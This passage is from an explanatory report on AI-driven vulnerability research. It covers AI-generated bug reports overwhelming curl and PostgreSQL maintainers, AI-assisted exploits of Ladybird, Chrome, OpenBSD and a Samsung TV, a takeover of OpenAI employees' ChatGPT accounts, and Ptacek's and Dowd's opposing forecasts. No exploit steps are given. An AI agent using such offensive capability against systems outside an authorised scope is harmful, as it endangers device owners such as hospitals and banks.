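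By autumn such reports were rare. Stenberg was receiving large numbers of good reports, but many described bugs with no security consequences, and people using the same tools sent him duplicates. He said AI was "great at finding bugs" but "still weak at understanding security context". Working out whether a report describes a vulnerability takes him hours or days, and the better reports take longer. Fixing a confirmed bug is usually quick, but the reports rarely include a fix.

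PostgreSQL, a widely used database, had the same problem on a larger scale. Its yearly release came two months later than usual, which Simon Willison attributes mainly to the large number of vulnerabilities reported with AI.

Meanwhile, exploits had reached harder targets. In April *MAD Bugs*, by the security company Calif, described taking over Ladybird, a young web browser, in a few hours. Calif estimated that an attack on Chrome would take a specialist team months, because Chrome has eighteen more years of defences. By July Calif was publishing on "Hacking Chrome with AI", and on 16 October it published an exploit that gains full control of OpenBSD through a 37-year-old bug.

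A working exploit still doesn't show how much of the work a model did. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how they combined two flaws in July to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. To prove it without reading anything secret, they used an employee's account to propose a change to OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI can verify that proposal, but it isn't evidence of a model's part in the break-in.

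### Ptacek's forecast and Dowd's reservations

Thomas Ptacek, who found and exploited vulnerabilities for a living for 15 years, thinks agents will replace most human vulnerability research. He made this forecast in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published on 30 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. He argues that models already encode a vast amount of source code and every documented type of bug, and that they can keep testing an exploit long after a person would get bored. He also expected open Chinese models to have the same abilities within nine months, which fits Dullien's account of how competitors catch up.

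Ptacek tells readers not to worry too much about Chrome, iOS and Android, whose makers have expert staff and update them automatically. He is more concerned about the routers and printers that every regional bank and hospital chain uses. Skilled attackers have mostly ignored these devices because a browser exploit is worth more, but agents can attack everything, and many of the devices are hard to update. Schneier expects models to do worst on unusual software, such as that in medical devices and industrial controls, because it differs from what they learned in training. For ordinary consumer devices, the evidence favours Ptacek. Calif reported in April that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had gained full control of a Samsung television after Calif gave it a foothold.

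None of the veteran researchers Ptacek consulted disagreed with the direction of his forecast, but some thought he made it sound too easy. One expected layered defences to keep exploits difficult even after bugs became easy to find. Another pointed out that many techniques have never been documented and doubted that agents would rediscover them all. Dullien had made a similar point in 2024. Ptacek answers that most exploit development needs no new science, and that his own most damaging findings tended to be boring.

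Mark Dowd, who runs the offensive security company Vigilant Labs, is more reserved. In April, Security Conversations' *Mark Dowd on AI hacking, exploit chains, zero-day sales* (2026) gave its hosts' summary of his view, that "Mark Dowd in a box" is not quite the threat the hype suggests. The interview treated finding bugs and building exploits as separate problems, and covered whether AI would affect sellers of cheap and expensive exploits differently. Dowd has a commercial interest in the answer, as Anthropic does in its own results.

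As far as is known, Dullien has not publicly sided with either man. His 2024 argument about unwritten knowledge supports Dowd's caution. His 2026 explanation of reinforcement learning, however, gives reason to expect that a model that can write an exploit once in a hundred tries will soon do it reliably.
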